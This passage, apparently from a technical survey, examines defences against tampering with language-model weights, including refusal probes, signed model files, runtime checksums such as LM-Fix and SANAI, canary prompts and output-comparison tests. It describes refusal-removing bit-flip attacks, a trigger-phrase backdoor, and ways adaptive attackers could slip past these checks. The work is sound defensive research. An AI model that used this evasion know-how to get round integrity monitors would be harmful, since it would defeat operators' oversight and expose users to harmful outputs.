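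Other ways of changing the weights can have the same effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a safety-trained model that became less likely to refuse after a little fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Its internal signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying appeared earlier and became stronger. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports a fine-tuned "uncensored" model whose refusal direction was largely intact. Because of this, a probe that looks for harmful requests may still work on the model, but the paper's checks for missing safety training didn't detect the change.

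A probe against misuse needs to detect harm, which is different from detecting that the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that activations at the last token of the user's request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow the request, activations mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

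To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals were different, researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal tended to make the model answer yes, while strengthening the refusal signal made it answer no, as if it were simply declining.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed. Their detector based on this signal, Latent Guard, still worked after the fine-tuning. It matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 on various jailbreaks. This is the strongest evidence that a probe could survive tampering, but it may not apply to bit-flip attacks, which make large changes to a few weights, whereas fine-tuning makes small changes to many.

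A probe may also fail after an attack because it relies on a fixed boundary learned from harmful and harmless activations in the intact model. Both groups can end up on the harmless side of that boundary, even if they remain separate from each other. Coalson and colleagues show that the flips moved the activations for harmful requests in the middle layers of Qwen2-7B away from their positions in the intact model. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of 200 requests, which isn't enough to tell whether the activations would have crossed a probe's boundary.

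Reading earlier layers wouldn't solve the problem, because the flips affect the layers that are most useful to a probe. At layer 4, activations in the tampered Qwen2-7B were virtually the same as before, because the attack had flipped no bits in the layers up to that point. But harmful and harmless requests weren't yet separate at that layer, even in the intact model.

An attacker who knew the probe's coefficients could also look for bit flips that keep its score low. In Anthropic's production system, this would also weaken the separate classifier, which examines only the exchanges that the probe passes on. An operator could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of all traffic straight to the classifier. Researchers could measure the risk by flipping bits in software instead of hardware and running an existing probe on the altered model.

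## Can checks on the weights catch tampering in time?

A weight integrity check can expose tampering before anyone asks the model a harmful question. Operators can already check model files reliably when they load them. But bit flips happen later, in memory, so catching them requires checking the weights again while the model serves customers. Several research systems now do this, and in tests they catch published bit-flip attacks. None appears to have been tested against an attacker trying to remove a model's refusals without triggering the check.

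### Signed model files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An operator who has the correct hash can therefore check whether a 140 GB model has changed by recomputing its hash and comparing the two.

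The operator still needs a trustworthy source for the correct hash. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site can probably also replace a hash published next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

The current standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard treats a model as a bundle of files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program writes a manifest listing each file's path with its hash. One signature covers the whole manifest. Publishers can use their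 own keys or certificates, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

A valid signature and matching hashes show that the holder of the key signed the list of hashes and that the files haven't changed since, but not whether the model is safe.

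*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack of the kind that checks on the weights protect against. The researchers attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The model uses the words in the prompt to look up learned values in a large table, and a small set of other weights controls how those values enter the computation. The researchers changed only these controlling weights, which make up 0.019% of the model. They trained two altered versions, each for a different set of harmful requests. When a request contained a secret trigger phrase, the two versions gave harmful answers 47.8% and 64.0% of the time. Without the phrase, the rates were 0.9% and zero. An operator who tested the model without knowing the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

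The researchers also wrote a program that checks the signed manifest before the model loads. It recalculates every hash and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or altered. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, because even a tiny change to a file changes its hash. The check has to cover every file that contains weights, since checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack, which left that table unchanged.

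Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, or one signed after an attacker took over the publisher's keys or build system. This limit matters for their own attack, since in one route they describe, the attacker alters the files and signs them again. An operator who accepts only the publisher's signature would reject the backdoored model if it were signed with the attacker's own key, but would accept it if the attacker could sign as the publisher.

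The program also can't detect changes made after loading. If a bit flips in GPU memory, the file on disk stays the same, so checking the file again won't help. Sharif points out in a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the answers a model produces. Signing each answer could show which model version the service claims to be running, but showing that the weights were intact would also require checking them in memory.

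### Checksums on a running model

A full cryptographic hash is slow on an ordinary processor, which makes it hard to catch tampering by repeatedly hashing the weights in GPU memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that SHA-256 takes several minutes on a 100 GB model. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need less computation. Early ones such as RADAR, NeuroPots and ModelShield came from work on smaller networks, and RADAR's original timing tests used image classifiers.

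RADAR divides the weights into groups and stores a short checksum for each. *Rotated Robustness* tests a version for language models, with 512 weights per group and a two-bit checksum. The checksums take up only about 0.05% of the model's size, but two bits have only four possible values, so many different changes produce the same checksum. A simple sum also misses changes that cancel out, such as when one flip adds 64 to a weight and another subtracts 64 from a different weight in the same group. In each of three models, an attacker who knew about RADAR could reproduce a catastrophic one-bit failure by flipping two bits.

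RADAR's response to an alarm can also do harm, because it suppresses the whole flagged group instead of restoring the original weights. When the researchers flipped bits at random across four models, RADAR ruined the model in every trial, whereas the undefended models failed in at most 3.4% of trials. The test used between 860,000 and 16 million flips, far more than a targeted attack needs. Still, an operator who detects damage should restore the weights from a trusted copy where possible.

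A message authentication code (MAC) is much harder to evade than a plain checksum. It is a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key, and an attacker without the key can't work out which changes would leave the tag valid. The key must be stored where the attacker can't read it. GPU memory isn't safe enough, because the GPUBreach attack gained read and write access to all of it.

Operators can reduce the cost by checking only some of the groups each time. If each check covers a randomly chosen share $q$ of the groups, and an attacker has changed weights in $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one change within $n$ checks is

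$$1-(1-q)^{kn}.$$

With $q$ at 1% and 25 altered groups, one check catches the attack 22% of the time and ten checks catch it 92% of the time. If the attack flips a single bit, ten checks have less than a 10% chance of catching it. Checking the groups in rotation guarantees that a single flip is detected within 100 checks, but a predictable schedule could help an attacker who can change the weights and then restore them.

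### How long a flip can go unnoticed

A check can't finish faster than the GPU can read the weights. If a model occupies $S$ gigabytes and the memory delivers $B$ gigabytes per second, the check takes at least $S/B$ seconds. NVIDIA's published bandwidth is 768 GB/s for the RTX A6000 and 4,800 GB/s for the H200, a recent server card. In half precision, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB and one with 70 billion takes up 140 GB.

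| Method | Speed | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000, reading at full speed | 768 GB/s | 18 ms | 182 ms |
| H200, reading at full speed | 4,800 GB/s | 3 ms | 29 ms |
| H200, checksums in software | About 150 GB/s | 93 ms | 0.93 s |
| Ordinary processor, SHA-256 | About 0.6 GB/s | 25 s | 4 minutes |

The 140 GB figures are for a single card. In practice, operators split a model that size across several cards, which can check their shares of the weights in parallel.

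The speed of roughly 150 GB/s is calculated from delays measured in *Rotated Robustness*, where RADAR's checksums added about 44 ms per token to a 6.5 GB model and 72 ms to a 10.9 GB model. This is about a thirtieth of what the card's memory can deliver, so better software could probably make the checks much faster. The last row assumes that "several minutes" for 100 GB means three minutes.

Suppose the service sends 20 answers per second (an invented figure) and checks all its weights at regular intervals, using the software checksums on an H200.

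| Time between checks | GPU time used, 14 GB | GPU time used, 140 GB | Answers sent before detection, average | Answers sent before detection, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.3% | 93% | 10 | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 0.9% | 9.3% | 100 | 200 |
| 1 minute | 0.16% | 1.6% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 0.003% | 0.03% | 36,000 | 72,000 |

These counts assume that the check catches every flip and that the service stops as soon as a flip is caught. A check every minute looks practical for most services and would sharply limit an attack meant to mislead many customers or run up their bills. It is much weaker against someone who wants a single forbidden answer, because that person can send the question within seconds of the flip.

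A service could close this gap by holding each answer until the next check passes. If checks ran every ten seconds, customers would wait up to ten seconds longer, and the service couldn't show text as the model generates it. Holding answers still wouldn't stop an attacker who can write to memory freely and restores the original weights before each check. Rowhammer flips are harder to undo, because each weak cell normally flips in only one direction.

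### Checking each weight as the model uses it

Because a model reads its weights again for every token, a check built into this step needs no extra pass over the memory and leaves no time between checking a weight and using it. The difficulty is storing the check data. *SILK* (2026) explains that message authentication code (MAC) tags on large blocks take up less space, but the chip has to read more data to verify each one. SILK hides its check data in the lowest bits of four-bit weights, which increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by less than 0.4% on average.

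*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) also stores check bits inside the weights, but these can repair damage. For language models stored as eight-bit integers, it calculates 88 check bits from the top four bits of each of 12 weights, 48 bits in all. The code can correct up to 12 wrong bits. The check bits replace the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes do little harm, so the model takes up no more memory.

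This design can always correct attacks that flip only sign bits, because each group has 12 weights with one sign bit each, and the code can correct 12 errors per group. Other attacks could overload a group by flipping several bits per weight. SANAI therefore uses a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights among different groups, so that an attack on one small part of the model doesn't concentrate its errors in a few groups.

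The researchers tested language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, flipping bits in software. The SilentStriker attack, described earlier, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a general-knowledge test from 70% to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%. In all 20 trials on Qwen2-0.5B, SANAI detected and exactly repaired SilentStriker attacks of up to 100 bit flips, without a false alarm.

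They also tested attackers who knew how the code worked. On Qwen2-0.5B, an attack that took 26 flips on the undefended model took about 600 on the defended one when the attacker knew the layout of the groups. With the keyed scattering, an attacker without the key couldn't do lasting damage even with 1,300 errors. An attacker with the key could overload groups again, and although this caused less damage than before, 650 errors were still enough to ruin the model.

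These tests of informed attackers are more demanding than most in this field, but they leave some gaps.

- SANAI protects only part of the model. By the paper's own formula, the language-model settings leave room to protect about 41% of the weights before check bits start to spill into the protected layers. In one test on an image classifier, SANAI corrected all the errors in the protected layers, but accuracy still fell to 1.5% because the attack had also hit the rest of the model.
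- The language-model tests left out the output layer, which is the part that BitHydra attacks.
- The main tests measured accuracy and perplexity, not refusals. SANAI protects the layers that matter most for ordinary performance, and these may not be the ones an attacker would change to remove refusals.

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a small hardware checker that examines weights on their way from memory to the processor. In a simulated chip, it added 0.41% to the area and caused no delay. It detects any change of up to four bits in a block of 16 weights and leaves the repair to software. Operators can't add such a circuit to the GPUs they already own, and the researchers tried it only on a small chip design running an image classifier.

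The checker also can't replace a MAC. It masks the check bits with a secret sequence, but the underlying code is linear, so a given change to the data always requires the same change to the check bits. An attacker with full write access could therefore change both and still pass the check without learning the secret. This would be much harder with Rowhammer, because it takes at least five flips in the right places within one small block.

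### LM-Fix and its fixed test input

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the weights indirectly, by running the model. When the operator first deploys a trusted model, LM-Fix runs it on a fixed sequence of tokens and stores the numbers the model computes just before it picks the next token. Later checks repeat the test and compare the new numbers with the stored ones. Because LM-Fix compares these numbers and not just the chosen token, it can detect changes too small to alter that choice.

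In the strictest setting, LM-Fix works as follows.

1. The model writes its answer to a customer, and the service holds it back.
2. LM-Fix runs the test input and produces one token.
3. If the numbers match the stored ones exactly, the service sends the answer.
4. If they don't, LM-Fix repairs the model, and the service generates the answer again.

This order closes the gap between check and use for flips that are still present when the test runs. An operator can instead run the test every few minutes, which adds less overhead but lets the model release answers between tests. The researchers argue that longer intervals are safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. That was reasonable in 2025, but GPUThor has since needed only about a minute with ECC off. Attackers can also search for weak cells before they attack the victim's model.

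To measure detection, the researchers flipped 500,000 single bits at random in each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The paper recommends 200 tokens and reports detection of more than 94% of single flips on average, though five of the ten models were below 94%. Its measurements of the extra running time used answers of up to 200 tokens. A service that mostly gives short answers would have a larger relative slowdown, because the test takes the same time regardless of answer length.

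LM-Fix detected nearly 100% of attacks with several flips. This is expected if the flips are independent, because at a detection rate of 91.1% per flip, the chance of missing every flip in a five-flip attack is $0.089^5$, or about 6 in a million. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The researchers call them safe, which is probably right for random flips, though perplexity doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

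The repair starts with clearing the cache and running the test again, in case the fault was there. If the numbers still don't match, LM-Fix compares the output of each layer with a stored copy to find the damaged layers. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, and a wrong weight in column $j$ affects only output $j$, so the wrong outputs reveal the damaged columns. LM-Fix then turns the table by 90 degrees and repeats the test to find the rows. For test input $t$, with value $x_{ti}$ at row $i$, the error in output $j$ is

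$$y'_{tj}-y_{tj}=\sum_{i} x_{ti}\,\Delta_{ij},$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the unknown error in each suspect weight. Each test input provides one equation, so enough inputs make it possible to solve for all the errors. For example, if only one weight is wrong, its test input is 3 and the output is 48 too high, the weight must be 16 too high. LM-Fix treats the stored bits as whole numbers in this step, which avoids rounding and recovers the exact original weights.

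LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer, and its repairs were more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. An attacker who overwrote a whole layer would exceed the 50-weight limit, and the operator would have to reload. The stored reference data took up 1.9% to 5% of the model's size. Repairing the weights doesn't remove the cause of the faults, so LM-Fix alerts an administrator if faults keep returning.

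### Would LM-Fix survive an attacker who expects it?

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix against PrisonBreak and one other published jailbreak attack, with 5 to 25 bit flips, and it caught every case. But they used only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and tested no attack designed to avoid detection.

An adaptive attacker would look for flips that leave the test result unchanged. This should be difficult for most weights in an ordinary model, because the test uses nearly all of them and any visible difference counts. But some weights are used only when certain words appear. Each token has its own row in the table that turns tokens into numbers, and a 200-token test reads at most 200 of these rows. Some models also use this table to score the next token, in which case the test may cover all of it. Published attacks have targeted this table. The lookup table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next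 has the same weakness, and so do mixture-of-experts models, where the test may never reach some of the experts. LM-Fix's tests didn't include any mixture-of-experts models.

TOPLOC, a related method, verifies a model's answers using a fingerprint of its last layer. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), it can miss changes that preserve the final activations, including some edits to the weights. LM-Fix works differently and may not have the same problem, but the finding suggests that operators should compare several layers, not only the last. They could also keep the test input secret and change it often, although each new input needs a fresh reference from a trusted copy.

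Exact comparison may also cause false alarms. Computers round after each step of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the result. In half precision, numbers just above 2,048 are spaced two apart, which gives

$$(2048+1)+1=2048, \qquad 2048+(1+1)=2050.$$

GPUs add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests they process together. The same test on undamaged weights could therefore give slightly different results on a busy server than on an idle one. The paper doesn't report tests under changing batch sizes or with arithmetic that varies between runs.

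An operator could probably avoid the problem by running the test alone, always with the same software and type of GPU, but this would make it harder to fit the test between customers' requests. Allowing small differences would be easier, but the test would miss more flips. A hash of the stored weights avoids the problem because it compares bits and doesn't depend on rounding, but LM-Fix can catch faults that a hash would miss, such as altered library code that changes the model's calculations.

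### Making each flip less harmful

Like weight clipping, *Rotated Robustness* reduces the damage from flips instead of detecting them, but it does so by changing how the model stores its weights. If a weight changes by $\Delta w$ and the activation it multiplies is $x$, the layer's output changes by $x\,\Delta w$. Flips therefore do the most harm in the weights that multiply a model's few very large activations. *Rotated Robustness* traced some catastrophic failures in OPT-125M to weights that multiplied an activation of about 6, while nearby activations were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2.

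The defence mixes the large activations with others before the multiplication and adjusts the stored weights to compensate. With activations $X$, weights $W$ and a rotation matrix $Q$,

$$XW=(XQ)(Q^\top W),$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. The result stays the same, apart from small rounding differences. Spreading one activation evenly over $n$ positions divides its size at each position by $\sqrt n$. Over 1,024 positions, an activation of 6 would contribute only about 0.19 to each, so no single weight would have so much influence.

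The researchers then attacked eight models by searching for the most damaging bits to flip. Without a defence, 2 to 18 flips were enough to push perplexity above 100, a level at which the model is practically useless. With the defence, two small models lasted for 79 and 99 flips, and the other six were still below that level after 100 flips. Even an attacker who knew the defence needed between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes to reproduce a particular one-bit failure, though an attack using a different set of flips might succeed with fewer.

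With the rotation, processing the prompt took 5% to 14% longer, and generating each token took 0.5% to 10% longer. A similar rotation designed for compressing models gave nearly the same protection on the larger models, so operators who already use one may have some protection.

The defence covers only the eight-bit weights in a model's main layers. It leaves out the token table and the scale factors that convert integers back to ordinary numbers, and flipping one bit in a scale factor can change many weights. The tests measured only perplexity and accuracy, so they don't show whether the defence protects refusals. PrisonBreak chooses flips that leave ordinary text almost unchanged, and these may not depend on the few large activations that this method spreads out. The defence doesn't detect tampering, so the operator still needs a separate check to find and repair damaged weights.

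### Why a weight check passes every jailbreak

Even a perfect weight check can't detect a prompt-level jailbreak. The check passes whenever the weights in use match the approved weights, and a jailbreak changes only the prompt. LM-Fix can't detect one either, because it tests the model with its own input rather than the customer's.

A passed check can still help the operator investigate a harmful answer. If the check ran at the right time, altered weights are an unlikely cause, and the operator can concentrate on the prompt, the surrounding software and the KV cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a separate hash check for the KV cache.

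## Can tampering be noticed from the model's outputs?

An operator can check whether an answer is harmful and whether the approved model wrote it. Harmful-content classifiers check only for harm. A successful prompt jailbreak makes the approved model itself write harmful text. When a tampered model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president, the text is harmless, but the approved model didn't write it.

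Researchers have developed several sensitive tests of whether a service is running the right model. Most are meant to catch companies that quietly switch to a cheaper or altered version. None appears to have been tried on a model with a few flipped bits.

### Canary prompts

A canary prompt is a fixed test request whose correct response the operator knows in advance. An operator could look for the kind of damage that Coalson and colleagues caused by sending the model harmful requests that it should refuse and counting how many it answers. In their software test, Llama-2-7B answered 1.3% of these requests before the attack and 86.8% after 25 bit flips.

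Suppose the operator sends five canaries and raises an alarm if the model answers two or more. If the model answers each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4 .$$

The test would flag a tampered model about 99.9% of the time and an intact one about 0.2% of the time. Run hourly, it would raise around 14 false alarms a year, and the operator could dismiss nearly all of them by repeating the test with five different prompts.

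The same rule works less well for a model that refuses less reliably. Qwen2-7B answered 13.8% of the harmful requests before tampering and 69.2% after the attack with real memory faults. Five canaries would catch that attack 97% of the time but raise a false alarm in 14% of checks. Using twenty canaries, with an alarm when the model answers at least eight, would catch the attack 99.8% of the time and raise a false alarm in 0.4% of checks. The operator could also use only canaries that the intact model always refuses.

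Real answers aren't fully independent. The tampered Llama-2-7B still refused 21 of the 159 test requests and would probably refuse many of the same ones again, so sending the same five canaries every hour mostly repeats one test. An attacker who knew the canaries could also look for bit flips that preserve those refusals. Drawing the canaries from a large private collection would help with both problems.

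Canaries also have to reach the altered copy of the model. An input filter would block most canaries that are plainly worded harmful requests, so the operator has to bypass the filter when sending them. A large service runs many copies of a model, and a bit flip in one GPU's memory changes only one of them. The operator can test each copy directly, but an outside customer can't choose which copy answers.

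### Changes that canaries miss

Canaries work against PrisonBreak because it changes the response to almost every harmful request. If a change affects only a share $f$ of the possible test requests, $n$ canaries include at least one affected request with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n .$$

If a change affects one request in 1,000, the operator would need about 4,600 canaries for a 99% chance that at least one is affected. If the change activates only on a secret trigger phrase, $f$ is practically zero. The two backdoored models that Fogel and colleagues trained gave harmful answers to at most 0.9% of requests without the trigger, so refusal canaries would have shown nothing unusual.

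The flips in *TFL* are similar, because an operator would see the planted answers only by asking about the first US president or the highest mountain. Altered answers from a corrupted cache can also be coherent and appear only for requests with a particular opening, so a canary with a different opening would miss them.

### Accuracy tests

A general accuracy test covers more ground than a handful of canaries, but it takes many questions to reveal a small decline. The five models that Coalson and colleagues attacked with real faults scored 63% on average beforehand and lost 3.3 points. Suppose the operator knows the original accuracy $p_0$ exactly, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to $p_1$. The number of questions needed is about

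$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 .$$

That comes to about 1,340 questions, or 1,400 for a model that starts at 50% accuracy. Even that many wouldn't always reveal tampering. When the researchers attacked Llama-3-8B in software, its average accuracy didn't fall at all.

An accuracy score also hides changes that cancel out. If tampering turns seven right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, the score falls by only three although eleven answers have changed. An operator who has stored the intact model's answers can instead count how many have changed. If tampering changed one answer in ten (an invented figure), a 30-question test would show at least one change 96% of the time. However, an intact model sometimes changes its answers too, so a changed answer doesn't prove tampering.

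### Comparing token probabilities

Tampering can shift a model's probabilities without changing the word it picks, so comparing the probabilities reveals smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this with a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and a single token of output. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers collected ten responses from each of the two models they were comparing and averaged the values for each token. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the two averages for token $i$, the difference between the models is

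$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right| .$$

They judged whether $S$ was unusually large by repeatedly shuffling the 20 responses into two random groups and counting how often those groups differed by more than $S$.

They tested the method on 290 modified versions of five open models, which they had fine-tuned, pruned (setting some weights to zero) or altered with random noise. They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that a modified model gets a higher difference score than an unmodified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The probability test reached 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year to run every hour. A test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878 and would cost $332 a year at the same frequency. The probability test reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, the smallest share they tried, while the algebra test needed one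 in 16 to be removed.

The researchers note that a test of the first token could miss a change in the model's tendency to stop writing. They consider such changes rare, but the BitHydra attack causes one. An operator would be more likely to catch it by tracking how many answers reach the length limit.

Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned probabilities. But a company testing its own model can always access that model's probabilities, and LM-Fix uses such numbers to check for bit flips.

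For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by $\Delta$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is, the model picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}} .$$

When two tokens have exactly equal scores, the model picks each one half the time. If tampering then moves the score difference $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.01 and the temperature is 0.001, the model picks the first token 99.995% of the time. If the scores had differed by 1 before the tampering, the same shift would not have visibly changed the model's choices.

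The method finds these prompts by sending random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. A later check sends five of the prompts three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely next tokens, it gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so a repeated answer from one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If the model is unchanged, all five prompts would give repeated answers only about once in 1,000 checks.

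This method detected modified versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.9, or 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

### Testing a service from outside

Both of these methods can compare a service with its own past. A customer may instead want to know whether it matches the model that the developer published. Much of the later work builds on Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Their test collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy, with the same prompts and settings. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within a set do. The researchers count the positions at which two answers to the same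 prompt have the same token. With $\bar k$ as the average count, $P$ for the trusted copy and $Q$ for the service, they calculate

$$D=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\,\bar k_{PQ} .$$

The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or about 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that had been quantised or watermarked, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

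The test works poorly when only some answers come from the wrong model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance when 20% of answers came from a substitute model. A customer would get the same mixture if one of a service's five copies of the model had been tampered with and requests were spread evenly across them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also considers providers that divert only some requests, and uses a local copy of the model to judge how likely each answer was.

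The more recent *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does better on mixtures and allows for the different ways an honest company might run the same model. The test met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

Flipped bits could still be harder to detect than a substitute model, which may word most of its answers differently. A model attacked by PrisonBreak handles ordinary requests almost as before. In the 2025 comparison by Chauvin and colleagues, Model Equality Testing had an AUC of only 0.67 and worked reliably only when half the weights had been removed. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, also cautions that passing doesn't certify a service as faithful.

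### Replaying answers on a trusted copy

An operator can also have a trusted copy check the answers that customers actually received. The main obstacle is that a service normally picks tokens partly at random. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get around this by reusing the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. For each possible token $i$, the service adds a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's score $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats the calculation with the trusted weights and the same seed. If the service chose $t^*$ and the verifier would have chosen $\hat t$, the gap is

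$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}) .$$

With an honest service, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly, so their gap is zero. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is larger than ordinary variation would explain.

On three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, this method detected four-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a KV cache stored in eight bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the service also supplies a compressed record of the model's activations, two tokens are enough to detect four-bit quantisation.

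| Method | What the tester needs | Output per test | Detection | Smallest change reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | Text | 10 answers to each of 100 questions | AUC 0.88 | One weight in 16 removed |
| Model Equality Testing | Text and reference answers | About 250 answers | 77.4% at 5% false alarms | Half the weights removed |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 single tokens | AUC 0.92 | One weight in 1,000 removed, or fewer |
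| Near-tied prompts | Text at the lowest temperature | 15 single tokens | AUC 0.90 | About one step of fine-tuning |
| DiFR, tokens only | Weights and seed | 300 tokens for four-bit weights | AUC above 0.999 | Eight-bit KV cache, with up to 5,000 tokens |
| DiFR with activations | Weights and activation record | 2 tokens for four-bit weights | AUC above 0.999 | Eight-bit KV cache, with up to 20 tokens |

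(The researchers calculated the DiFR figures only for false-alarm rates below 1%, a stricter standard than the other AUCs. The first three entries in the last column come from the 2025 comparison.)

Replaying real requests can catch changes that canaries miss. If a model tampered with by *TFL* answers "Harrison" when a customer asks who the first president was, the trusted copy should score "Washington" far higher. But the operator has to pick that exchange for checking. Replaying a random 1% of traffic gives a 63% chance of picking at least one of 100 wrong answers and a 95% chance of picking at least one of 300. This would add only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing needed, because a model can read a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one.

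The published method might miss a single wrong name, because it averages over many tokens and limits the effect of any one large gap. An operator looking for rare planted answers should examine the largest gaps individually. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several versions side by side, since the best settings for finding rare errors differ from those for finding quantisation.

The verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling method, so a company can check its own closed model but outsiders can check only open ones. At temperature zero, token selection isn't random, so outsiders don't need the seed. A dishonest provider could exploit this by running the proper model only for requests at that temperature. Flipped weights affect requests at every temperature, so for detecting bit flips it matters more that the trusted copy runs on a machine the attacker can't reach.

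Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to rerun the model, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 800 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

### How visible would 25 flips be?

The changes in these tests are quite different from those in a bit-flip attack. Quantisation changes almost every weight slightly, and removing one weight in 1,000 from an 8-billion-parameter model changes 8 million of them. PrisonBreak changes at most 25 weights, but typically multiplies each by 256 or 65,536. The smallest change of one kind that a method can detect is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects the other kind.

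It is unclear whether comparing probabilities would work, because PrisonBreak's search limits how much the flips can disturb ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues checked each flip against the original model's answers to 100 ordinary prompts. They accepted a flip only if the average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) stayed less than 0.01 above the original model's. This limit applies to the combined effect of all flips so far, so even after 25 flips the tokens of those answers were at most about 1% less likely on average ($e^{-0.01}\approx0.99$). Larger changes to individual tokens could still cancel out in the average, and a test that compares each token's probability separately might find them.

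An attacker could also impose a stricter limit. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers reduced it to 0.001 and the attack success rate stayed the same. Nobody seems to have measured how closely a tampered model can imitate the original on ordinary text while still answering harmful requests. Researchers could test this without any Rowhammer equipment by flipping the bits in software and running each detector on the tampered model.

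### False alarms

Even at temperature zero, an intact model may give different answers to the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same input. The cause is the rounding problem described earlier for LM-Fix.

These differences mostly begin where two tokens are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (2026) therefore rechecks only the steps with close scores. Rechecking 15% to 19% of steps made the answers of two models fully repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) holds tokens back until a second calculation confirms them. That calculation uses the same model, so it wouldn't expose tampered weights, which would affect both results. But repeatable answers would make it easier to compare a service with a separate trusted copy, because any difference would indicate a real change, at least when both run on the same software and type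 of GPU.

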